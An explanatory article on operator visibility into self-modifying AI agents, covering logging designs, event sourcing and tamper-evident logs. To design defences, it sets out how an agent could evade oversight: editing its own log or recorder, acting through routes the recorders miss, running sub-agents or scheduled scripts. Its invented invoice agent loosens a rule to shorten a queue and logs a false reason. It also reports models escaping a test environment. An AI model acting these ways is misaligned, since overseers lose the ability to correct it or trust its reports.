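# Operator visibility into AI agents that modify themselves: logs, self-modifications and decisions

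## What an operator needs to see, and which parts of an agent can change

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as searching files, running programs or spending money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Operators of ordinary software keep logs so that they can reconstruct failures, and they can usually assume that the program that failed is the one they installed. That assumption can fail for an agent that writes code because, if its permissions allow, it can edit the instructions and code that govern its own behaviour. An old log may then describe a version of the agent that no longer exists. Operator visibility is the ability to find out what such an agent did, how it changed itself and why it made its decisions. The strictest demand is for full transparency, with everything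 open to inspection.

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source agent that pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet. While it runs, it can edit its source code, install tools and write itself new skills. In the README, the file that introduces the software to users, Conway Research promises that every modification is "audit-logged and git-versioned" (git is the standard tool for keeping successive versions of code) and that the agent's creator has "full audit rights to every change". The README also advertises "No human operator required", so the agent keeps running whether or not the creator reviews its changes.

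The creator's right to audit the agent depends on a log that the agent may be able to alter. Conway Research stores the history in a folder among the agent's own files and gives the agent shell access, so it can run commands on a Linux machine. The README lists the files that the agent cannot modify, which are the constitution (three fixed rules of conduct) and the core laws, but the list does not include the audit log. The code may well protect the log in some other way, but a creator who relies on the audit right needs to know whether it does. It is also unclear how much of the agent's reasoning the creator may audit. In the third rule of the constitution, Conway Research grants the creator full audit rights and then instructs the agent to guard its reasoning, strategy and prompt against manipulation, without explaining how the agent should tell an audit from an attempt to manipulate it.

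### The people and the parts

An agent's supervisor is whoever reviews its conduct and can correct or stop it. This is often the operator, and sometimes the developer or a regulator. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, divide the roles a little differently. In their scheme, developers build the system, a deployer operates it and serves it to users, and users give it instructions. A company that runs an agent for its own accounts department is both deployer and user, so the single word "operator" is more convenient for discussing who answers for the agent's conduct.

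An agent has two parts, the weights and the harness. The weights are the numbers in the model that training sets, and they determine its outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. The harness is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control flow, and the code that runs and scores the agent. Many researchers call roughly the same thing the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, so an agent at time *t* is the pair (θ*ₜ*, Σ*ₜ*). It defines self-improvement as an update to either part that the agent itself brings about.

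A self-modification, or mutation, is any lasting change an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, harness or weights, whether or not it improves anything. An agent's lineage is the chain of parent versions behind its current version. A trace is the ordered record of a single run. It contains the inputs, the tool calls and their results, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

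An invented example helps distinguish these. A wholesaler runs an agent that matches customers' payments to invoices. Each night the agent reads the new bank entries and runs a short matching script. If a payment carries the invoice number and the exact amount, the script marks the invoice as paid. It sends all other payments to a clerk. Customers' habits change, so the wholesaler lets the agent rewrite the script. The wholesaler is the operator, and its finance manager is the supervisor. One night the agent loosens the rule so that a payment up to 2 percent short counts as a match. The next night a customer pays €985 against an invoice for €1,000, and the script marks the invoice as paid.

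### Actions, self-modifications and decisions

Closing the invoice is an action, because it affects the world outside the agent. Loosening the rule is a self-modification. Choosing a 2 percent tolerance over leaving the rule alone is a decision, and the finance manager will want to know the reason for it. Foreign banks may have been deducting transfer fees, so that honest payments kept going to the clerk. Or the agent's instructions may reward a short queue, and loosening the rule was the easiest way to shorten it. The manager can't tell which from the edited line of code, because it is the same in either case.

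In a log of actions alone, the entries from before and after the edit would look nearly identical, because both would show that the script ran and an invoice was marked as paid. The edit changed what "paid" means, and the manager can see this only if each entry also records the version of the script that produced it. A complete history of the script would show the new tolerance but not which invoices were marked as paid because of it. Neither record contains the reason for the edit. The chain of thought may contain one, though the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

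Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand why a system generated a particular output. An operator who asks for every reason behind every decision is therefore asking for more than visibility in their sense.

### Four depths of self-modification

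Self-modifications also differ in how far down they reach, and an operator who watches one layer can miss a change in another.

Memory and instructions are the outermost parts of an agent that can change. As it runs, the Automaton writes and revises SOUL.md, a file that describes its own identity. The wholesaler's agent might keep a file of notes that includes "this customer always rounds down; accept". If the model reads that note before every run, the note can change which invoices get closed, just as an edit to the script can, but a version history that covers only code will not contain it.

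The layer beneath the text is the harness code, which includes the matching script. Programs were already rewriting their own rules in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat described EURISKO. It stored its problem-solving rules as objects in the programming language Lisp and could generate, alter and test them. Ren and colleagues recall a 1987 criticism that much of EURISKO's practical success depended on a human user, who judged the output and removed unproductive rules. The Automaton and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, both edit their own harness code. The harness also contains the code that writes the log, so an agent with unrestricted access to it can change how its behaviour is recorded as well as the behaviour itself.

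A change to the weights is harder to read. Ren and colleagues sort the methods by the source of the learning signal, which can be examples the model generated, its own evaluations of its output, or experience from acting in an environment. The wholesaler's agent would change its weights if it retrained its model each weekend on the clerk's corrections. Ren and colleagues consider updates to the weights slower but more stable, and updates to the scaffold typically faster and easier to reverse. Many agents cannot alter their weights at all, because they rent a model from another company. The Automaton is one of these, and can use models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When its money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model. This is strictly a built-in rule and not a mutation, but the agent's decisions then come from different weights. An operator who logs only edits would miss the switch,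 because nobody has edited code or trained anything.

The deepest change is training a successor. In the 1960s, I. J. Good imagined machines able to design more capable machines. Chan and colleagues treat a modest version of this as a present concern, since an agent could train, fine-tune or otherwise program another agent. In 2024 they saw no way to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent. If the wholesaler's agent trained a small model to do the matching and handed the work over, its own log might stop showing activity while invoices were still being closed. The Automaton raises a similar difficulty, though it copies itself instead of training a successor. It rents a new machine, funds a wallet for the child and writes the child's first instructions. Conway Research tracks the lineage and passes the constitution, including the clause about the creator's audit rights, on to every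 child. The README doesn't make clear whether a child's "creator" is the human at the start of the line or the agent that made it.

At any of these depths, a careful agent changes itself in several steps. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes its performance, proposes an update, tests it, deploys it, monitors the result and rolls the update back if things get worse. For the invoice agent, the test might be to run the new rule over last month's payments. An operator who stores only the deployed versions loses the test results and the rejected proposals, which are often the best evidence of what the agent was trying to achieve. Operators need this evidence even when they don't suspect bad intent. Qu and colleagues point out that attempts at self-improvement can damage behaviour that worked before, and they count reliable self-modification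 among the unsolved problems.

### Four tests for a record

To judge whether a record provides "full transparency", it helps to ask separately whether it is complete, intact, intelligible and timely, because a record can have some of these properties without the others.

A complete record covers every action, self-modification and decision within its scope. A record can be incomplete even if nobody deletes anything. The Automaton runs scheduled tasks in a background process while its main loop sleeps, so a record of only the main loop's turns would omit those tasks. The wholesaler's trace might include every call to the tool that updates its ledger. If the agent rewrites the script to update the ledger directly, closures will no longer appear in the trace, even though every entry in it is accurate.

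A log is intact if no entry has been altered or removed since the harness wrote it. An agent with write access to the log could remove the line about the 2 percent tolerance. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but does not necessarily prevent them. It also does not guarantee that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent recorded transfer fees as its reason when the real reason was the length of the queue, an intact log preserves the false reason.

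Whether a record can be understood depends on the reader as well as the record. The finance manager can understand a one-line change to a tolerance. If the agent reorganises the whole script every night, the manager may not know which payments the script accepts, even with a complete copy of every version. A weekend of retraining is even harder to understand, because the raw difference between two checkpoints is a very long list of changed numbers.

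Finally, the information must arrive while the supervisor can still use it. A €15 shortfall is easy to chase the next morning, but much harder once several thousand invoices have been closed under the tolerance. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised a related objection in February 2026, when the Automaton's developer announced an agent that earns money to cover its own costs. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, Buterin argued against lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". Audit rights over every change shorten that distance only if someone exercises them soon after the change.

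These properties can conflict. Chan and colleagues observe that more detailed logs are more useful but cost more, take more expertise to analyse and intrude further on privacy. For the wholesaler, recording every comparison the script makes would make the log more complete but could easily make the one edit that mattered hard to find.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the vocabulary in policy discussions of agent visibility comes from Chan and colleagues, although they present their proposals as extensions of existing monitoring and logging schemes. They assess three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, lists the same three. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support identifiers and to work with developers to understand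 how agents behave.

An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It can be as simple as a header on a request to a bank's computer system. Chan and colleagues would let it carry an "agent card" with details such as test results for the underlying system, the agent's permissions and tools, and the people responsible for it. An agent that modifies itself can make its card outdated, because the card describes the agent as it was when someone examined it. If the wholesaler's agent presented a card from March, the wholesaler's bank would not learn from it about a rule the agent adopted in April. The identifier would therefore have to specify the agent's version, and someone would have to renew the card after each significant modification.

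Real-time monitoring means checking the agent's activity as it happens, usually automatically, so that the deployer can flag or block something before it does harm. The deployer does not need to store anything. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers already offered customers terms under which they kept no logs but still watched for abuse. The method suits clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool or a cap on usage. It can also pause an unusually large transaction until the user approves it, much as a bank does. It would miss the 2 percent tolerance unless the wholesaler had thought to write a rule about edits to the script.

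Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs for later investigation, whether or not the law requires them. Chan and colleagues say the logs can also include the agent's internal reasoning, its memory management, and changes to its state, such as weight updates. They add that investigators may have to combine logs from different agents when one continues another's work, and that logs may have to last longer than the agent they describe. This is normal for a self-modifying agent, since each version continues the one before. Logging also reduces privacy. The invoice agent's log, for example, would hold customers' bank details. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader only the detail and the number of records that a legitimate purpose requires.

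*Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that visibility into AI agents is limited, partly because they work at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring. It also notes that developers can build agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which no human agent does. Chan and colleagues caution that visibility is not sufficient by itself, since people who can see a harm may lack the power to stop it.

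All three measures are easiest to apply when a deployer runs the agent and sees its inputs and outputs. For agents that people run on their own hardware or on rented machines, Chan and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could ask its large customers for proof of visibility measures, and a bank could refuse requests from agents without identifiers. An agent might still get round the bank's refusal by using its website as a human would. Qu and colleagues consider a more extreme case, an agent that earns its own money and copies itself from host to host, and so keeps running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. They concede there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves this way for long. If one did, there might be no one left to read its log, and an investigator would have to start from any records kept by its hosts and bank.

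## Recording what an agent does

Suppose the wholesaler's agent runs at two in the morning, with the 2 percent tolerance already in its matching script. The model outputs a tool call, which is text requesting the use of one of the agent's tools, in this case the script. The harness detects the call and starts the script as a separate program. The script compares the €985 payment with the €1,000 invoice, accepts the match and calls the tool that updates the ledger. This tool sends an encrypted request over the network to a server run by the company that hosts the ledger, and the server marks the invoice as paid.

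The operator can place a recorder at almost any step along this route. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes recorders inside the agent's software from recorders that intercept its traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system. An inside recorder can directly access details that only the agent's software holds, but an outside recorder doesn't depend on that software, which is a considerable advantage when the agent can rewrite it.

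### Where a recorder can sit

A recorder inside the agent's code is usually a wrapper, a small function that runs before and after one of the harness's functions. A wrapper around the ledger tool can record that the agent asked to close a particular invoice, and a wrapper around the model can copy the reasoning text from its reply. Wrappers don't record actions that bypass the functions they surround, such as when a script updates the ledger directly. An agent with permission to edit its whole harness can also delete the wrappers.

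A gateway is a server through which the operator routes the agent's calls to models and tools. It can keep every request and response in full, and the operator can put it on a machine where the agent has no account. The gateway would record the request to close the invoice but not the comparison of €985 with €1,000, which happened inside the script. Its log also covers only the traffic that passes through it, and if the script holds the ledger's password, it can connect to the ledger directly. The operator can prevent this by keeping the password in the gateway and blocking all other connections.

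An operator can see more from the operating system, because a program can't open a file, start another program or use the network without going through the kernel, the system's core. On Linux, an operator can use eBPF to attach small recording programs to the kernel, which first checks that they are safe to run. *AgentSight* (2025), a research tool, uses eBPF to collect an agent's traffic with its model, as evidence of what the agent intended, and its requests to the kernel, as evidence of what it did. A recorder in the kernel would register the matching script and any other program the script started.

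The kernel recorder often doesn't capture what an event means. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring software, released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF recorder in October 2026. The project warns in its documentation that the recorder can't always recover details specific to an application. The kernel's record might therefore show a connection to the ledger without showing that an invoice had closed. An agent with an ordinary user account shouldn't be able to remove such a recorder, but an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could. Kernel-level records can also miss events when nobody interferes. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks the relations between processes and files, describes event loss as a problem that earlier auditing systems tried to reduce with buffering.

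A recorder on the network, such as a firewall's log, is harder for the agent to reach because it runs on a different machine. It captures addresses, times and data volumes, but encryption usually hides the contents. According to TechTarget, OpenTelemetry's eBPF recorder can read the contents because it captures each request inside the encryption library, before the request is encrypted. However, this recorder runs on the agent's machine, and it might still miss requests from a script that uses an unfamiliar encryption library.

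For the invoice agent, a wrapper and a gateway would work well together, because the wrapper records detail and the gateway keeps a copy that the agent can't edit. If the gateway's log contains a closure missing from the wrapper's log, the finance manager knows that the wrapper failed or the agent bypassed it.

### One action as a record

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a standard record for every point at which information moves between an agent's working context, its memory and the outside world. The harness writes the record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A simplified record of the closed invoice, with invented values, might look like this:

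| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and cause | Event 48213, which event 48209 triggered |
| Time | October 5, 2026, 02:14:07 UTC, from the harness's clock |
| Agent and version | Invoice matcher, harness version 18, script version 42 |
| Model | Name of the model requested and name of the model that responded |
| Input | Payment of €985.00 and invoice 20817 for €1,000.00 |
| Action | Close invoice 20817 (call 9917) |
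| Result | Ledger's reply to call 9917: invoice paid |
| Authorisation | Permission 12, from the finance manager, for script version 41 |

The version and the authorisation are most useful together, because an operator can then see that the finance manager gave permission for version 41 of the script but version 42 used it. Existing logs often lack the information for this comparison. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers replayed agent logs through a monitor that checked rules about the order and timing of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so for rules that depended on an agent's history, the monitor could only flag risky types of action.

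The result needs a link to the call that produced it. In the same replay study, a single planted line of text defeated a simple check on where information came from in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. A customer's email to the wholesaler could similarly imitate a reply from the ledger. If the harness accepts only what the ledger returns in response to call 9917, it won't record the imitation as the call's result.

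Even a complete list of tool calls can omit the cause of an action. Long-running agents save space by summarising older parts of their working context, which is called compaction. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the user's constraints. If the finance manager had told the agent never to accept short payments from one customer, and a summary dropped that instruction, the closure would still look ordinary in a log of tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia would also record which constraints each summary kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript.

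They assume, however, that an attacker can't modify the harness. A self-modifying agent may have permission to modify it, so their design protects the record only if the recording code is outside the part the agent can edit. They also leave two problems unsolved. An attacker might steer the agent onto a route that isn't logged, or flood the harness with events.

Recording what an agent does can take little time or storage. Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs with deliberately introduced faults, and report that logging and simple checks added only microseconds. If each record took up 500 bytes, a million would fill half a gigabyte. Full prompts and replies can take far more space, and a check that calls another model adds the time and cost of that call.

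### AgentTrace and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Investigators can combine records from different programs more easily if the programs use the same fields. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that sorts an agent's events into three groups, which it calls surfaces.

The operational surface contains the agent's own function calls. AgentTrace wraps each public function and writes one event when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. The cognitive surface contains exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning marked separately in its output. The contextual surface contains interactions with outside systems such as databases, files and web services. In the invoice example, the call to start the script is operational, and the model's stated reason for it is cognitive. The request to the ledger is contextual if it comes from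 a program in which AgentTrace is running.

Events on all three surfaces have the same outer fields, including the time, the agent's name and a unique identifier. Two other identifiers mark the whole run and the single operation within it. An investigator can use them to match the model's reasoning to the function call and database request that followed.

AgentTrace is better suited to debugging than to auditing an agent that might interfere with its own log. Its operational events contain summaries of inputs and results, so they might show that a function succeeded without showing the €15 shortfall. The agent continues working if recording fails. If the remote log is unavailable, AgentTrace writes to a local file, which a self-modifying agent might be able to access. The shared fields do not include the agent's version or its authorisation. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that the overhead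 is low but report no measurements.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) adopts the three surfaces but sends the events to an isolated store. The agents' environment can add events to the store, but the agents can't read or change earlier ones. This protects the entries but doesn't guarantee that they contain enough detail. For example, a public benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used records browser clicks by element number and omits the text of the button or link. An investigator could see that an agent had clicked on something, but not whether the click had saved a file or deleted it.

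AgentTrace can export its events to OpenTelemetry, where the basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation that can be linked to the larger operation containing it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardise field names for AI agents. The fields include the agent's identifier and version, the model requested and the model that responded. These last two fields would show the Automaton's switch to a cheaper model if its software filled them in.

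The application supplies the version field as free text, such as "1.0.0", so if the agent rewrites its script without changing that text, later spans will show the old version. A fingerprint that a separate program calculates from the agent's files would be safer. The conventions also make it optional to record prompts, replies and system instructions, partly because these can contain personal data. An operator who keeps the defaults may therefore have no record of a change to the agent's instructions. The agent conventions had no field for authorisation before OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026.

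The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, listed changes to them in each version from 1.37 to 1.41 and found no public timetable for a stable version. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that their separate repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. By then the conventions had grown to cover planning, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Wang, who writes for a company that sells a gateway, adds that the spans do not record a model's private reasoning and exist only if the agent's software or a recorder produces them.

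### Rebuilding the agent from its log

In all these designs the agent does its work and a log describes it, so a change can take effect even if no recorder catches it. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, reverses this arrangement. Yohei Nakajima, who created the early agent BabyAGI, built an open-source system called ActiveGraph in which the log determines the agent's state. The technique, event sourcing, is common in data systems. A bank can calculate an account's balance by starting from zero and applying every deposit and withdrawal in order. More generally,

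*Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)*,

where *eₙ* is the latest event, *Sₙ₋₁* is the state before it, and *f* is the fixed rule for applying an event. Replaying the log means starting from the initial state and applying *f* to each event in turn.

ActiveGraph's state is a graph of objects and the relations between them, such as a claim and the document that supports it. Small units called behaviours run when a change to the graph matches their conditions. Some are ordinary functions and some call a language model. Behaviours add new events to the log, and the system updates the graph from these events. Outside code never changes the graph directly. Each event contains its type, content, time and actor, and can point to the event that caused it.

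Suppose the wholesaler rebuilt its agent this way and stored the tolerance as an object in the graph. To loosen the rule, the agent would have to add an event that changed the tolerance from zero to 2 percent. Without that event, the tolerance would still be zero and the €985 payment would go to the clerk. An unlogged change has no effect within the system, but this protection doesn't extend to anything outside the graph, including files and the real ledger. If the agent also had shell access and edited the code of the matching behaviour on disk, ActiveGraph would have no general way to force that edit into the log.

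Nakajima demonstrates the system with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can use the log to trace a claim about revenue back to the source document and the model request that produced the claim. All the model and tool responses came from stored samples, so the demonstration tests the record-keeping, not how well the agent works with a live model.

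The same design could help an operator investigate a self-modification, because ActiveGraph can copy a run up to a chosen event and continue the copy with different settings. The wholesaler could go back to just before the tolerance changed, keep the old rule and compare the two outcomes. If a run has 200 steps and the copy diverges at step 150, the operator pays for new model calls only from that step on. Nakajima argues that such comparisons would suit a self-improving agent, but did not build or evaluate one. The paper also contains no evidence that ActiveGraph improves task performance. It leaves open how to order events when several machines write to one log, and a run with a million events would have to be replayed from the beginning.

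### Why replay is imperfect

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. ActiveGraph therefore stores each reply with a fingerprint of the full request and reuses the reply during replay. In strict mode, it also runs the behaviours again and compares each new event with the recorded one, stopping at the first difference. This can expose, for example, a behaviour that depends on the time of day.

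Such a replay reconstructs what the agent did, but it doesn't show how likely the model was to do it. The finance manager might want to know whether the agent would have loosened the rule without the instruction that rewarded a short queue. Removing that instruction changes the request, so no stored reply matches it and the system has to call the model again. One new reply would be weak evidence, because the model might reply differently on another attempt.

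Outside services may also have changed by the time the manager investigates. The customer may have paid the missing €15, and the bank may have corrected an entry. The replay has to use the ledger's stored reply, because repeating the original request could change the ledger again. Replaying the record also doesn't undo the first closure.

Model providers also retire old versions. The operator can still use the stored replies but can no longer query the model that made the decision, and a newer model might answer differently for reasons unrelated to the invoice. An operator that runs its own model can avoid this by keeping the checkpoint and the software needed to run it.

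Even the full text of a request may omit something that influenced the reply. Servers often keep the results of earlier calculations in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the agent had abandoned a line of work but the server still held cached results from it. Those results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request did not contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in long sessions whose state the server keeps between turns, and they propose recording the cache's identifier with each action.

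### Actions that escape the record

An agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent with its own working context. If both record the same run identifier, an investigator can join their logs, but the link breaks if even one program fails to pass the identifier on. If the invoice agent started a subagent on a rented server, the wholesaler's machine might record little more than the first instructions and a network connection, so the operator would need a recorder on the rented server as well.

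A local script can also run after the agent stops. The invoice agent might schedule a script for six each morning, when none of its wrappers are running. A kernel recorder would still register the script, but the script's immediate parent would be the operating system's scheduler. To connect the script with the agent, an investigator needs to know which process wrote it. *Agent-Warden* tracks the relations between processes and files, which could supply that link. In one of its two storage designs, the kernel releases this information when the process or file disappears, so an operator who wanted a long history would have to copy it elsewhere first.

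Shared infrastructure makes it harder to tell which agent acted. If the invoice agent and a purchasing agent log in to the ledger under one account, the ledger's history will show the same user for both. Giving each agent its own account solves this. A shared memory store connects the agents less obviously, because a note from one can influence the other. Each memory entry therefore needs to identify the agent that wrote it, and Shah and Kathrotia include this in their proposed record.

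Some actions leave a direct record only with a third party. The ledger company's server log may be the only direct evidence of when the invoice's status changed, and the wholesaler may have no right to see it. Zhang and colleagues recall that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators of such an attack need the victim's records as well as the operator's. An operator also lacks some of the records when its agent deals with someone else's agent. Zhang and colleagues could log an outside agent's messages but not its prompts or reasoning. If a customer's agent persuaded the invoice agent to accept a short payment, the wholesaler would have only its own side of the exchange and the messages it received.

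The wholesaler can check for some of these gaps by comparing the ledger's list of closed invoices with the agent's event records each morning. A closure without a matching event would reveal a route the recorders don't cover or a recorder that has stopped working. Without the comparison, a failed recorder is easy to overlook because an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry pointed out in November 2026.

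## Making logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

The morning comparison between the ledger and the agent's records works only if the records haven't been altered since the recorder wrote them. An agent that can edit its log could invent an event for every unexplained closure. The usual rule in computer security is that whatever is being recorded must not control the recorder. Cryptography helps when an operator can't fully achieve this, and also when the operator has something to hide.

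### The reference monitor

The rule goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was concerned about a legitimate user writing a program that switches off the operating system's security controls. A self-modifying agent with shell access is in much the same position as that user. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

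GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check during most of its own work, including work it did for users. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor wouldn't have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

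Anderson wrote about access to data, but the requirements suit a recorder equally well. A wrapper that the agent can delete isn't tamper-proof, and a gateway can miss actions if a script can reach the ledger without it. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. If the wholesaler exempted the matching script from recording to save space, it would have to stop the agent from rewriting the script, even though rewriting it was the reason for having such an agent.

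### A hash chain with four entries

A hash function, written *H*, turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))*,

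where *e(i)* is the *i*th entry and *h(0)* is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The wholesaler's log might contain the four entries below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. The last column contains the hashes that result if someone edits the second entry to blame the finance manager for the new tolerance.

| *i* | Entry *e(i)* | Original *h(i)* | *h(i)* after the edit |
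|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 4: run starts with script version 41 | 5b0e | 5b0e |
| 2 | October 4: agent raises tolerance to 2 percent (version 42) | c713 | 90fa |
| 3 | October 5: script closes invoice 20817 on payment of €985 | 2ed8 | 7146 |
| 4 | October 5: run ends | a46f | 1bc9 |

An accountant who recalculates the chain from the edited text gets 90fa for the second entry, while the log still contains c713. If the culprit replaces c713 with 90fa, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its hash, 2ed8, was calculated from c713. If the culprit also replaces the third and fourth hashes, the whole chain matches, and the only remaining evidence is that the log now ends in 1bc9 instead of a46f. Nobody can detect that change unless someone kept a copy of a46f out of the culprit's reach.

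### Keys that the machine destroys

Another way to stop the culprit from recalculating the chain is to use message authentication codes, which are fingerprints that only the holder of a secret key can produce. But the logging machine needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine could find the key and forge old entries.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey protect earlier log entries by changing the authentication key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted server start with the same key, *A(0)*. After writing entry *j*, the machine calculates the next key, *A(j+1) = H(A(j))*, and destroys the old one. Nobody can run the hash function *H* backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out any earlier key. The server can derive every key from *A(0)*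 and use it to check the matching entry. The intruder can therefore delete old entries but can't write replacements that would pass the check. This property is called forward security.

The machine also encrypts each entry with a separate key, which depends partly on the entry's type. The server can therefore let a reviewer read some types of entry and not others. The wholesaler could show its accountants every self-modification without showing them customers' bank details.

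Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who has taken over the machine can make it log anything from then on. They also say that cryptography can't prevent deletion. Preventing it takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout, and the server can detect a deletion only when the machine next contacts it. A machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the server doesn't need their scheme, they point out, because it can send each entry as soon as it writes it. The invoice agent is online all night, so the wholesaler should probably do that and use changing keys only to cover network failures.

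A self-modifying agent may take over the recorder by making an edit rather than breaking in. If the harness logs every edit before applying it, the last trustworthy entry will be the one recording the edit that gave the agent control. But an agent with administrator rights might have copied the keys from memory long before that edit. Kelsey made the general point, in a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

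### Witnesses

A log is harder to protect from its owner than from an intruder, because the owner may have held every key from the start. If the wholesaler wants to hide the loosened rule from its outside accountants, it can delete the second entry, recalculate the chain over the other three and hand over a log in which every hash matches.

A witness is an outside party that records the number of entries in the log and the latest hash at regular intervals. If the accountants had noted "4, a46f" on October 5, the wholesaler would have to show them a log whose fourth hash was a46f. The shortened log has only three entries, and adding a filler entry would produce a different hash. But if the accountants had last visited after the first entry, they would have only "1, 5b0e", and the shortened log would pass. A witness therefore protects only the entries made before its latest visit.

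Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an August 2026 article about a logging tool for agents, recommends a witness because an owner can delete a day's records and reseal the chain. It also claims that a chain held by its owner proves that nobody altered a record. That claim is too strong, because an owner who can reseal the chain after deleting a record can do the same after editing one.

The owner might also keep two versions of the log, one for the accountants and one for a regulator, each internally consistent. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's owner is completely untrustworthy and have auditors compare the hashes they receive, which would reveal the two versions. They stress that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. An owner who knows that nobody will ever check a particular hash can change the entries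 that hash covers without being detected.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Auditing a hash chain is inefficient. To check one entry against the latest hash, an auditor must process every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this takes about 800 megabytes of data for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. An auditor who must receive every entry also learns a lot about the wholesaler's customers.

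A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, the log's owner first hashes each entry separately, giving *L₁* to *L₄*, and then calculates

*P = H(L₁, L₂)*, *Q = H(L₃, L₄)* and *R = H(P, Q)*.

*R* is the root, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. Editing any entry changes that entry's hash and every hash above it, including the root.

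An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the third entry is there, the wholesaler gives the accountants that entry, *L₄* and *P*. The accountants calculate *L₃* from the entry, *Q* from *L₃* and *L₄*, and *R* from *P* and *Q*. If the result equals the root they already hold, the entry is in the log. The wholesaler supplies only two hashes, and the accountants do not have to read the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

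A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the log grows to eight entries, and the four new ones have their own root, *S*. The root of the whole log is then *H(R, S)*. A witness that kept *R* needs only *S* to calculate the new root and compare it with the one the owner has published. If the owner had edited the second entry, the first half of the tree would no longer have the root *R*, and the owner could not find a value of *S* that made the calculated root match the published one.

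Crosby and Wallach's history tree handles logs of any length, including lengths such as seven entries, where the arithmetic is less tidy. The owner can recalculate the root of any earlier version by ignoring the entries added since. A proof contains at most two hashes for each level of the tree, so a log of 1,048,576 entries would need at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. For the log of 80 million events, the prototype's proof that an event was present took up about 3 kilobytes, and the prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

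The history tree can also carry flags. If the recorder flags each self-modification, every hash above a flagged entry carries the flag too. The accountants could then ask for a list of all the agent's changes to itself and receive a proof that the list is complete, without reading any branch that has no flags. The proof assumes that the recorder flagged the entries correctly.

### Certificate Transparency

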